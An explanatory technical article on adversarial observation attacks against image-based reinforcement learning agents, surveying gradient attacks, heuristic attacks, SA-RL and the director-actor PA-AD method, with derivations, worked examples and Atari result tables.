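# The director-actor method for learned observation attacks on image-based reinforcement learning agents

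## Observation attacks on agents that play from images

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward over time. If the agent is a neural network that takes images as input, a change to an image too small for a person to notice can alter the network's output, as it can with image classifiers. An observation attack exploits this weakness by slightly changing the input a trained agent receives at each step, without changing the world it acts in, so that the agent earns less reward. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) first demonstrated such attacks on trained agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, using agents that play Atari video games. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a car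 that gets a bad GPS reading. The error does not move the car, but the car plans its route from the wrong place and may drive into a wall.

The agent under attack is called the victim. It finishes training before the attack starts, so its policy is fixed. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, proposed Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), a method for finding how low the victim's score can go when each change to its input must stay under a set limit.

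### Rewards, policies and values

The usual model of an agent's task is a Markov decision process, $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. The value of a policy at a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

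$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their survey of attacks and defences, ties the value of a state to the values of its successors:

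$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

This recursion lets a learning algorithm account for distant consequences by comparing each state only with the next.

### What an Atari agent receives, and how it acts

An Atari agent receives images of the game rather than the positions of the ball and paddles. In the standard format, which Huang and colleagues also used, its input is the last four frames, each converted to grey, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and rescaled so that brightness runs from 0 to 1. That makes 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. The input includes four frames because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The true state of the game is in the console's memory, but researchers commonly treat the stack of frames as the state, as Sun and colleagues do. The output is much smaller, since the full Atari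 controller allows 18 actions and Pong needs only six.

Sun and colleagues attacked two kinds of victim on these games. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it always responds to the same input with the same action. An advantage actor-critic agent (A2C) uses a network to assign a probability to every action, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. An attack changes a DQN's action only if it raises another action's estimate above the current highest, while even a small shift in an A2C agent's probabilities has some effect on average.

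A DQN agent's choice of move is a step function of the image, so its gradient is zero for almost all inputs and an attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image. Huang and colleagues solved this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, $\pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, which turns them into smoothly varying probabilities. The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the altered image, and the victim still plays the action with the highest Q-value. Sun and colleagues used the same softmax.

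### What the attacker may do

Formally, the attack is a function $h$ that replaces the true state $s$ with an altered one, $\tilde{s} = h(s)$. The victim acts on $\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})$ and the game moves on from $s$. A budget $\epsilon$ limits the alteration, here in the maximum norm:

$$h(s) \in B_\epsilon(s) = \{\tilde{s} : \|\tilde{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The attacker may change all 28,224 input values at once, but each by at most $\epsilon$. This limit applies to each step separately, and there is no limit on the total change over a game.

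These budgets are very small. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 levels of grey, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. In many of the cases that Huang and colleagues tested, a budget of 0.001 cut the victim's score by half or more, even though the altered images become identical to the originals once they are stored as 8-bit files. Rounding would erase such a change if the attacker could only tamper with the screen or the camera, so the experiment assumes the attacker can change the numbers just before they enter the network. It tests how fragile the network is more than it demonstrates a practical attack.

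These attacks are also white-box, meaning the attacker has the victim's network and can compute its gradients. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the game's rules and can't change the game directly. It can observe states, actions and rewards, but must learn the rest. White-box access is a strong assumption for an outsider, but anyone testing their own agent already has it.

### Finding the altered image

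Suppose the attacker has settled on some loss $J$ that it would like the altered image to increase, for instance $J = -\log \pi(a^+|\tilde{s})$, which grows as the victim's favourite action $a^+$ becomes less likely. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats $J$ as a straight-line function of the input near $s$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ then changes the loss by $\eta^\top \nabla_s J$, and if no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the best choice is to move every entry by the full amount in whichever direction helps:

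$$\tilde{s} = s + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J)$$

The loss goes up by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, which has 28,224 terms, one for each input. If the average slope is 0.05, a budget of 0.001 raises the loss by about 1.4, enough to cut the probability of the agent's preferred action to a quarter of its original value. With the same slopes but only 11 inputs, the loss would rise by less than 0.001, and the attack would have almost no effect. A larger image therefore makes gradient attacks more effective, although it also makes perturbations harder to learn.

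The straight-line approximation gets worse as the image moves away from $s$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever it strays:

$$s^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B_\epsilon(s)}\big(s^k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(s^k))\big)$$

In the maximum norm, the projection clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. PA-AD uses the one-step method against ordinary Atari agents, but against agents trained for robustness, Sun and colleagues used 30 steps of size $\epsilon/10$ for every attack in the comparison. PGD can do severe damage without planning. With ten steps per image and a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues lowered a standard DQN's Pong score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. A better attack could not lower the score further at that budget, which is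 presumably why the Pong comparison in the PA-AD paper uses a budget of 0.0002 for its DQN victim, about a twentieth of a grey level.

### Attacks with a fixed goal

FGSM and PGD need a specified goal. Earlier attacks used the same goal at every step of the game. Sun and colleagues mainly compare PA-AD with three of these heuristic attacks, to which they gave their own labels.

MinBest, the attack of Huang and colleagues, makes the victim's preferred action as unlikely as possible. A later variant keeps this goal and adds momentum to the gradient steps. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) objected that a victim driven off its best action may settle on its second best and lose very little. They aimed instead for the action with the lowest Q-value. Their attack is the basis of MinQ, which looks for the altered image $\tilde{s}$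 that minimises $\sum_a \pi(a|\tilde{s})\, Q^\pi(s,a)$. The Q-value is taken at the true state $s$ because that is where the action takes effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the original version used the altered state instead when computing the gradient of the Q-value, and that the corrected form worked better. MinQ needs a victim with a Q-network, so it does not apply to A2C.

MaxDiff ignores which actions are good or bad and makes the victim's action probabilities as different as possible from what they would have been without the attack. Zhang and colleagues introduced it as the maximal action difference attack and supported it with a theorem. The theorem shows that no attack within the budget can reduce the victim's value by more than a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities it can cause, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes).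 This guarantees that small shifts do limited damage, but it doesn't show that a large shift does much. The constant is also very large, since it contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 9,900 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The theorem is a reasonable argument for training agents whose probabilities barely move, but it gives an attacker little guidance on which way to shift them.

### Why the worst step is not the worst game

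All three heuristics treat each image as a separate problem. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic and illustrate their weakness with an agent whose map contains a trap. A myopic attack keeps the agent from making its best current move, while the strongest attack steers it into the trap over several moves, some of which the agent may have preferred anyway.

Sun and colleagues prove that MinBest can miss the strongest attack. The following example has the same structure as the one in their proof, with numbers added for illustration. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, the game ends with a reward of 0. If it goes right, it enters a room with two exits, one worth +10 and the other −10. Without an attack, the agent goes right half the time, and once in the room it picks the good exit with probability 0.8. The room is therefore worth 6 and the fork 3. Now suppose an attacker can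 shift any of these probabilities by up to 0.4. In the room, the attacker lowers the probability of the good exit to 0.4, which makes the room worth −2. At the fork, MinBest lowers the probability of the agent's best action, going right, to 0.1. The agent's expected reward falls from 3 to −0.2. An attacker who plans ahead instead raises the probability of going right to 0.9, which reduces the expected reward to −1.8.

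MinQ makes the same mistake at the fork because it uses the Q-values of the victim's own policy, which are calculated for a future without interference. Under those values, the room is worth 6 and the left exit is the worst outcome. MaxDiff may pick either direction at the fork, since both shift the probabilities equally. A victim's score under a heuristic attack can therefore be higher than its score under the strongest attack, and the size of the gap can't be determined from the heuristic result alone. This doesn't show that heuristic attacks are weak in practice, and the Pong result suggests that they aren't.

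### The strongest attack as a learning problem

What the attacker lacks at the fork is a sense of consequences, and reinforcement learning exists to supply one. In their 2020 paper Zhang and colleagues proved that, once the victim's policy is fixed, finding the strongest attack is itself a Markov decision process, in which the victim becomes part of the attacker's surroundings. The attacker's state is the true state, its action is the altered observation, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign flipped. The value left to the victim under the strongest attack satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

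$$V^*(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\tilde{s}) \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s')\Big]$$

Repeated application of the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to a single answer, so the strongest attack is a well-defined thing to look for. (The argument assumes a victim that responds only to its current input and keeps no memory of earlier ones.)

A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) turned the theorem into an algorithm in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They started with a gridworld where an agent earns +1 at a target and −1 at each trap, and where the attacker may misreport the agent's position by one cell. The agent always reached the target when left alone, but the trained attacker repeatedly made it run into a trap. The agent used no neural network, so the failure came from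 its policy and not from a fragile image processor. For larger tasks, they trained a network to output a perturbation, with one number for each input value. The algorithm clips the perturbation to the budget, shows the victim the result, and gives the attacker the negative of the victim's reward. It needs no gradients from the victim. This method is called SA-RL, or the pixel-space attacker when the input is an image. It beat all five other attacks they tried on four simulated robots with between 11 and 111 input values, but on Atari, where it must choose 28,224 numbers at every step, it barely lowers the victim's score.

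PA-AD still uses reinforcement learning, but the learned part of the attack no longer chooses pixels. Sun and colleagues divide the attacker into a director and an actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning and chooses only how the victim's behaviour should change at each step. For a DQN, it chooses which action the victim should take, and for an A2C agent, it chooses the direction in which the action probabilities should shift. The actor, which is unrelated to the one in "actor-critic", is not trained. It uses the victim's gradients to look for an image within the budget that produces the change the director chose. At the fork, the director would have to learn that the agent should go right, and the actor would have to find the pixels that send it there.

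## Why a learned attacker struggles to choose pixels directly

SA-RL samples its perturbations from a probability distribution that its network outputs, typically a separate bell curve for each input value. A policy-gradient method then adjusts the network to make choices more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The attacker samples 11 numbers per step on the smallest of the simulated robots and 28,224 on an Atari game, where the victim chooses among at most 18 actions.

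The attacker struggles because its output is so large, not because it has to read such a large image. The victims learned to play from the same images with roughly as much experience. Sun and colleagues trained the attackers for 5 million frames against DQNs that had trained for 6 million, and for 10 million frames against A2C agents that had trained for 10 million.

### How little random noise does

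A policy-gradient learner begins with random choices and improves only if some of them turn out better than others. A linear example shows how rarely that happens with pixels. Suppose that, near the current image, a perturbation $\delta$ shifts one of the victim's outputs by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$, and that all $d$ weights have the same size $w$ but different signs. FGSM matches every sign, so every term adds to the total. An attacker that tosses a coin for each sign gets a sum in which most terms cancel:

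$$\text{shift along the gradient sign} = \epsilon w d, \qquad \text{typical shift from random signs} = \epsilon w \sqrt{d}$$

The gradient attack's effect is larger than the typical effect of random signs by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 28,224 inputs, this factor is 168. In the earlier FGSM example, the gradient attack changed the logarithm of the preferred action's probability by 1.4. Random signs would typically change it by 0.008, so the probability would change by less than 1%.

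With 11 inputs, the factor is only 3.3, and an attacker tossing coins has about a 1 in 30 chance of getting at least half the maximum shift. With 28,224 inputs, that chance is below 1 in $10^{1500}$.

Equal weights give the largest factor. In general, the factor is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It would be about 134 if the weights followed a bell curve, and 10 if 100 inputs had equal weights and the rest had zero weight. Real networks aren't linear, but the success of one-step gradient attacks suggests that a linear approximation is fair at such small budgets.

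Noise this weak usually leaves a DQN's highest-valued action unchanged. The victim then plays as it would without an attack, and the attacker learns nothing from the reward. An A2C victim's action probabilities change, but the attacker observes only the action the victim samples. The attacker would need a very large number of games to detect that a probability had risen from 0.500 to 0.504.

### The noise in a policy-gradient estimate

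Policy gradients improve by degrees and small biases add up over many pixels, so the attacker doesn't have to find the whole pattern by luck. If 54% of the signs were right, the shift would be 8% of the maximum, already 13 times the typical random shift. But the attacker has to work out which way to bias each pixel, and it has only a score to go on.

The size of this problem can be calculated in the linear case. Let the attacker draw $\delta = \mu + \sigma z$, where $\mu$ is its current average perturbation, $\sigma$ sets the spread, and $z$ holds $d$ independent standard normal numbers. Let $v$ be the vector of slopes that the attacker needs, meaning how much its total reward $G$ rises with each input value. Everything else that affects $G$ contributes random variation with variance $\tau^2$. One trial gives the estimate

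$$\hat{v} = \frac{(G - \bar{G})\, z}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average total reward. The estimate is right on average, but its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{v} - v\|^2 = (d+1)\|v\|^2 + \frac{d\,\tau^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The first term remains even if nothing else in the game is random, because the attacker perturbs all the inputs at once, which mixes their effects. Averaging over $N$ trials divides the error by $N$, so it takes about 28,000 trials on the same image to reduce the error to the size of the signal. With 11 inputs, it takes 12 trials. If 5 million frames all showed the same image, the attacker would have enough data for about 177 such estimates.

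The second term depends on how much the perturbation affects the total reward compared with the rest of the game. Clipping limits the useful size of $\sigma$ to roughly $\epsilon$, but the spread from the rest of the game stays the same however small the budget. If the perturbation produces a tenth as much spread in the total reward as the rest of the game does, the number of trials required rises from 28,000 to about 2.8 million.

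These numbers give a sense of scale and aren't estimates of training time. A network applies what it learns on one image to similar images, so it doesn't need thousands of trials on each. It can also make progress with estimates much noisier than these. But the comparison between 11 inputs and 28,224 holds for any method that perturbs all the inputs independently and learns only from the resulting score.

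### Delayed rewards and a large output layer

Delayed rewards add to the variation that the attacker must average out. In Pong, the score changes only when the ball gets past a paddle, so the victim may lose a point many steps after a perturbation makes it move late, and the attacker perturbs every image in between. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards that matter lie mostly within the next hundred steps or so, during which the attacker draws about 2.8 million random numbers. Learning algorithms reduce this problem by estimating the value of each state to evaluate a step before its outcome is known, but they must learn those estimates from the same experience.

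Any attacker that plans ahead has to deal with delayed rewards, including PA-AD's director, which makes a much smaller choice at each step. Delay can cause trouble even when the attacker's output is small. On MountainCar, a control task with only two input values, SA-RL left the agent's score well above the minimum, and Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse rewards.

The output layer also becomes very large. Sun and colleagues used the same network design for the attackers as for their A2C victims, with 512 units in the last hidden layer. Connecting these to 28,224 outputs takes about 14.5 million weights, compared with 9,216 for 18 actions and about 1.7 million in the rest of a standard Atari network. The weights take up less than 60 megabytes, but the training algorithm needs much more memory. Sun and colleagues trained the Atari attackers with ACKTR, a policy-gradient method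 that rescales each layer's updates using a square matrix with one row and one column per output. For 28,224 outputs, the full matrix has nearly 800 million entries and takes about 3.2 gigabytes. Its size makes each update slow, but doesn't explain why SA-RL does worse than PA-AD after the same number of frames.

### SA-RL's scores on Atari

Sun and colleagues also tested a random attacker that moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down at random, exactly as in the linear example. They averaged each score over 1,000 games:

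| Victim | Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 |
| DQN | Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| DQN | RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 |
| DQN | Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| DQN | Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 8,152 |
| DQN | Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 1,693 |
| DQN | Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 202 |
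| A2C | Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 353 |
| A2C | Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 1,752 |
| A2C | Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A2C | Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,661 |
| A2C | Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 260 |
| A2C | RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 36,550 |

SA-RL did better than random noise in six cases, the same in four and worse in three. Its largest proportional advantage was on Tutankham against the DQN, where it lowered the score 9% further than noise did. On Seaquest, the DQN's score fell by almost a quarter under SA-RL, but it fell by nearly as much under random noise. The budgets were large enough for a strong attack, since PA-AD brought the same Pong DQN down to −21.

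SA-RL did learn something in a separate test on BankHeist. The A2C victim scored 1,228 without an attack. At a budget of 3/255, it scored 1,064 under random noise and 928 under SA-RL, and the difference between those two scores was about five times its standard error over 50 games. MinBest, which involves no learning, lowered the score further, to 697. A larger budget should give SA-RL more to learn from, because random perturbations can move the victim further, but it can't fully explain the result. SA-RL also beat noise on BankHeist at 1/255, or about 0.004, yet had no effect on the A2C Seaquest victim at 0.005.

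### What "intractable" means here

Sun and colleagues call it "computationally intractable" to learn perturbations directly on images. In complexity theory, a problem is intractable if no algorithm can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Their experiments show only that SA-RL failed within a fixed training budget, not whether it would have succeeded with 50 or 500 million frames.

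Theory doesn't settle how hard it is to choose pixels directly either. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies standard complexity results to the attacker's Markov decision process, showing that finite problems can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. This doesn't help with images because there are too many actions. Even an attacker that could only raise, lower or leave each input value would have $3^{28{,}224}$ possible actions per step. But the number of actions is a poor measure of difficulty, since FGSM finds the best of them under a linear approximation with a single gradient computation.

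SA-RL might also have done more damage on Atari with better tuning. For their robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each victim and reported the strongest. For Atari, Sun and colleagues list one learning rate per type of victim. SA-RL is sensitive to such choices. On a simulated walking robot, only one of 216 settings brought the victim's score down to between 1,000 and 2,000, the range that includes Zhang and colleagues' published result. PA-AD used the same learning rates and number of frames as SA-RL on Atari, so the comparison still shows that PA-AD was much easier to train.

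A method that needs too much training is unusable for many purposes, even if it would eventually work. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) discuss a defence that alternates between training an agent and training an SA-RL attacker against it. They note that alternating doubles the experience needed. They also describe high-dimensional problems such as Atari as difficult for this approach, which fits the evidence better than calling them intractable.

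### Learning fewer numbers

One way around the problem is to give the attacker less to choose, as Russo and Proutiere did in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019). According to Sun and colleagues, the method extracts a small set of features from the image and trains an attacker on those. In Pong, the features might be the positions of the ball and paddles. Sun and colleagues object that choosing and extracting features takes expert knowledge, which may be hard to get for more complex tasks. If the victim takes pixels as input, the attack also needs a way to turn changed features back into an image.

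The attacker could also use a coarser perturbation, but this would weaken the attack. If it divides each frame into blocks of 12 by 12 pixels and moves all the pixels in a block together, it chooses only 196 numbers instead of 28,224. In the linear example, each block contains 144 weights with different signs. If the signs are random, most of the weights cancel, and the largest possible shift falls to about a fifteenth of what it was. The change in log-probability in the earlier example would fall from 1.4 to about 0.09. The attack would weaken less if neighbouring pixels tended to have similar weights. Much of the power of a gradient attack comes from setting every pixel separately, which also makes the perturbation hard to learn by trial and error.

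*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the learned choice to a single number, the size of the perturbation at each step. A learned value estimate sets that size, and a separate component supplies the direction. The method aims to train robust agents with attacks that leave the task solvable, so it isn't a candidate for the strongest attack.

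### Learning through the victim's gradients

It is also possible to keep all 28,224 outputs and train them with a better signal. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, did this three years before SA-RL. They placed a perturbation network $p_\theta$ in front of a trained Pong DQN and treated the two together as a new DQN with a new goal. The victim's parameters $\phi$ stayed fixed, and Q-learning adjusted only $\theta$, using the loss

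$$L(\theta) = \big(y - Q_\phi(s + p_\theta(s),\, a)\big)^2$$

Here $y$ is the attacker's reward for the step plus the discounted estimate of what follows. The gradient of this loss passes back through the victim:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -2\,\big(y - Q_\phi\big)\left(\frac{\partial p_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\tilde{s}}\, Q_\phi(\tilde{s}, a), \qquad \tilde{s} = s + p_\theta(s)$$

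The last factor contains the slope of the victim's output with respect to every input value, which SA-RL has to estimate from rewards. Exploration is also easier. During training, the program replaced the victim's moves with random ones at a rate that fell from 100% to 10% over 40 million frames, so the attacker explored by trying Pong's six actions and never had to find a useful perturbation by adding random noise to pixels. The network also kept the image's height and width from layer to layer, so it didn't need a 14.5-million-weight output layer.

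Tretschk and colleagues' attack worked on input of the same size as in the PA-AD experiments. They rewarded the attacker whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side, not for making the victim lose. Without the attack, eight victims hit that area about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained from scratch to do so. A learned attacker can therefore choose pixels directly if it can use the victim's gradients. SA-RL struggles on Atari because it combines a very large output with learning from rewards alone.

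This doesn't show that the method would match PA-AD. Tretschk and colleagues limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, and their main setting allowed a length 84 times the maximum possible under PA-AD's budget for the Pong DQN. The changes were visible, though the researchers thought a human player could still have played normally. The loss may also be stricter than necessary, because it pushes the victim's Q-values towards the attacker's value estimates, whereas changing a DQN's move only requires the attacker's preferred action to have the highest Q-value. This could seriously weaken the attack when the budget allows only small shifts.

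Tretschk and colleagues compared their network with a simpler attack that separated planning from perturbing. A second DQN, trained from scratch for the new goal, chose the action it would have taken itself, and the attack used one FGSM step to try to make the victim take that action. Against the five victims that Tretschk and colleagues had trained, FGSM produced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time, and the attack did about as well as the perturbation network. Against three victims trained by OpenAI, FGSM succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time, and the attack did much worse. The planner had learned by playing the game itself, so it had no experience of choosing an action and seeing the victim take a different one. PA-AD's director trains with the actor and the victim in place, so it can learn which of its requests the actor can carry out.

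## Treating an altered image as an altered policy

An altered image affects the game only by changing the victim's actions, so PA-AD's director can choose a change in the victim's behaviour instead of choosing an image. A victim that receives altered images plays exactly like an agent that receives the true images but has a different policy.

### Why only the action probabilities matter

The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the next state and the reward depend only on the true state and the victim's action. Second, the victim chooses its action using only its current input. Third, the attacker chooses that input using only the current true state, by a rule $h$ that stays the same throughout the game.

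Under these assumptions, the victim takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|h(s))$. Now imagine a second agent that always sees the true state and has the policy

$$\pi_h(a|s) = \pi(a|h(s))$$

In every state, the two agents choose each action with the same probability, and the environment responds to each action in the same way. For both of them, the probability of any particular course of play is

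$$\Pr(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots) = \Pr(s_0) \prod_t \pi_h(a_t|s_t)\, P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)$$

The altered image appears on the right-hand side only through $\pi_h$, so two attacks that produce the same $\pi_h$ produce the same expected reward. Sun and colleagues call the change from $\pi$ to $\pi_h$ a policy perturbation. Zhang and colleagues had already used the same step in a proof in their 2020 paper, merging a fixed victim and a fixed attacker into a single policy so that standard results would apply.

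The first assumption defines observation attacks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also makes it for robots. It fails if the attacker changes the environment itself. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) also studies attacks on an environment's dynamics, which alter physical properties such as how a robot's mass is distributed. These attacks change $P$, and in general no change of policy has the same effect.

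The third assumption is easier to relax. If the attacker picks among several images at random, $\pi_h(\cdot|s)$ is the average of the probabilities those images produce. If the attacker uses the game's history, $\pi_h$ also depends on that history. Neither option improves the strongest attack against a victim without memory, because the attacker is solving a Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that uses only the current state and no randomness.

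The equivalence also separates what the attacker must know about the game from what it must know about the victim's network. In a game with finitely many states, the values under attack are

$$V^{\pi_h} = (I - \gamma P^{\pi_h})^{-1} R^{\pi_h}$$

where $R^{\pi_h}$ lists the expected reward in each state and $P^{\pi_h}$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, both averaged over the actions that $\pi_h$ takes. Once $\pi_h$ is known, the network has no further role. The fork example worked this way: the expected reward of −1.8 came from the probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, whatever images might have produced them. The attacker also has at most 17 numbers to choose, since the 18 action probabilities must sum to 1.

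This follows almost directly from the definition of $\pi_h$ and does not make an attack stronger. Finding out which policies the attacker can produce is harder.

### The policies within reach

The reachable policy set, which Sun and colleagues call the admissible adversarial policy set, contains every policy that some attack within the budget can make the victim follow:

$$\mathcal{B}^H_\epsilon(\pi) = \{\pi_h : h(s) \in B_\epsilon(s) \text{ for every } s\}$$

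The budget applies to each step separately, so the image the attacker uses in one state places no restriction on the image it uses in another. The set therefore has a separate part for each state, made up of the action probabilities that images near that state can produce:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon(s) = \{\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s}) : \tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)\}$$

A reachable policy is any combination of one member from each part. In the fork example, the probability of going right can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability of the good exit anything from 0.4 to 1. Every pair of values is available, so the reachable set is a rectangle, and the strongest attack is at one of its corners.

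The parts would no longer be independent if the attacker could alter only ten frames per game, because altering one frame would leave fewer alterations for later frames. They also depend on each other when an attacker reuses a perturbation. Pan and colleagues compute perturbations on a few selected frames and apply them to similar frames nearby, which saves computation. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, report that an attack can remain effective even if it adds the same perturbation to every observation. Such attacks can produce only some of the policies in the full set.

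If the victim's network is continuous, the part of the set for each state is connected and compact. The permitted images form a box with one dimension per input value, which is in one piece and includes its edges. A continuous function preserves both properties, and so does combining the parts for a finite number of states. Because the set is connected, the attacker can move the victim gradually from its own policy to any other reachable one without leaving the set. Compactness means the set contains a policy with the lowest value, so the attacker can reach that value and not just approach it.

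The set need not be convex. The network can map the box of images to a shape with dents or holes, so two action distributions can be reachable when their average is not. The result also assumes that the attacker can use every input value within the budget. If the input had to be an 8-bit image, rounding would erase the smallest perturbations, so a small enough budget would leave only the victim's own policy in the set.

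A DQN victim switches abruptly between actions as the image changes, so its reachable set in each state is a list of the actions that permitted images can make it take. In Pong, a state has between one and six such actions, and if it has only one, the attack has no effect there. The victim doesn't act on the softmax probabilities that attackers compute for a DQN, although those probabilities do form a connected set.

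The length of these lists depends on the budget. In one test on a Pong DQN, Sun and colleagues picked a random action other than the victim's choice and ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.005 to make the victim take it. The attack succeeded every time, which suggests nearly every action was reachable in nearly every state. Their main attack on a Pong DQN used a budget 25 times smaller, so its lists may have been much shorter.

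### A triangle of three actions

If a victim samples its action from three options, the possible action probabilities in one state form a triangle. Each corner represents a policy that always takes one particular action, and the centre represents one that takes all three equally often. The nearer a point is to a corner, the more likely that corner's action is. The victim's own probabilities are one point in the triangle. Altering the image can move that point only within a patch of the triangle, and PA-AD targets the patch's outer edge.

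The network determines the shape of the patch. For a small budget, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the probabilities by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the slope of each action's probability with respect to each input value. The furthest the attacker can move the probabilities, measured along a direction $u$, is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} u^\top J \delta = \epsilon \sum_i \Big| \sum_a u_a J_{ai} \Big|$$

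This distance usually varies with direction. If most pixels that raise the probability of action 1 lower that of action 2, and few pixels affect action 3, the patch is a thin strip parallel to the side joining corners 1 and 2.

Suppose the victim's probabilities for three actions are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). An attacker might be able to shift them to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) but not to raise the third above 0.25. No permitted image would then produce (0.35, 0.15, 0.5), even though both points are at a total variation distance of 0.3 from the victim's policy. A ball of radius 0.3 around that policy would contain both.

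A ball that encloses the whole patch is still useful to a defender, since it may overstate the damage but never understates it. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the victim's loss uses such a ball, with the largest reachable shift as its radius. But an attacker who plans over the ball may choose a policy that no image can produce.

Sun and colleagues use balls of this kind in some of their theoretical examples. Their proof that MinBest can miss the strongest attack assumes that the attacker can reach every policy within a fixed distance of the victim's. This assumption does little harm because the victim has only two actions in each state. The reachable probabilities then always form an interval if the network is continuous, and the victim can be designed to give that interval the required length. In another example, with three actions, they draw a disc of radius 0.2 around the victim's probabilities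 and let each attack choose a point in it directly. PA-AD finds the worst point, but the heuristics don't. The example tests whether an attack chooses the right policy, but not whether it can find an image that produces that policy.

### Attacks that replace the action

An attacker with access to the victim's controls could change the victim's chosen action instead of the image. Sun and colleagues show that this also perturbs the policy. If the victim is deterministic, the attacker replaces the chosen action with another within a set distance, such as a slightly different motor force. If the victim samples its actions, the attacker changes their probabilities by a limited amount.

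An attacker who can replace any action can make the victim follow any policy, but an observation attacker is limited to actions that the victim's network chooses for some image within the budget. For example, if no such image makes a Pong DQN move its paddle down in a given state, an observation attacker can't force that move there.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the policy perturbation PA-AD learns could also guide an action attack on the same victim. This could work if the action attacker's limits allowed the same perturbation, but it might not be the strongest action attack, because replacing actions may allow worse policies than altering observations does. They also write that an agent robust to policy perturbations is robust to both observation and action attacks. This is true only if the agent can withstand every policy that either attacker can produce.

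### Different images with the same effect

Many altered images produce the same action probabilities. To a first approximation, keeping 17 free probabilities fixed puts 17 conditions on the image, which leaves at least 28,207 independent ways to change it. For a victim without memory, all these images lead to the same expected reward, so an attacker who cares only about reward can treat them as one choice without weakening the attack.

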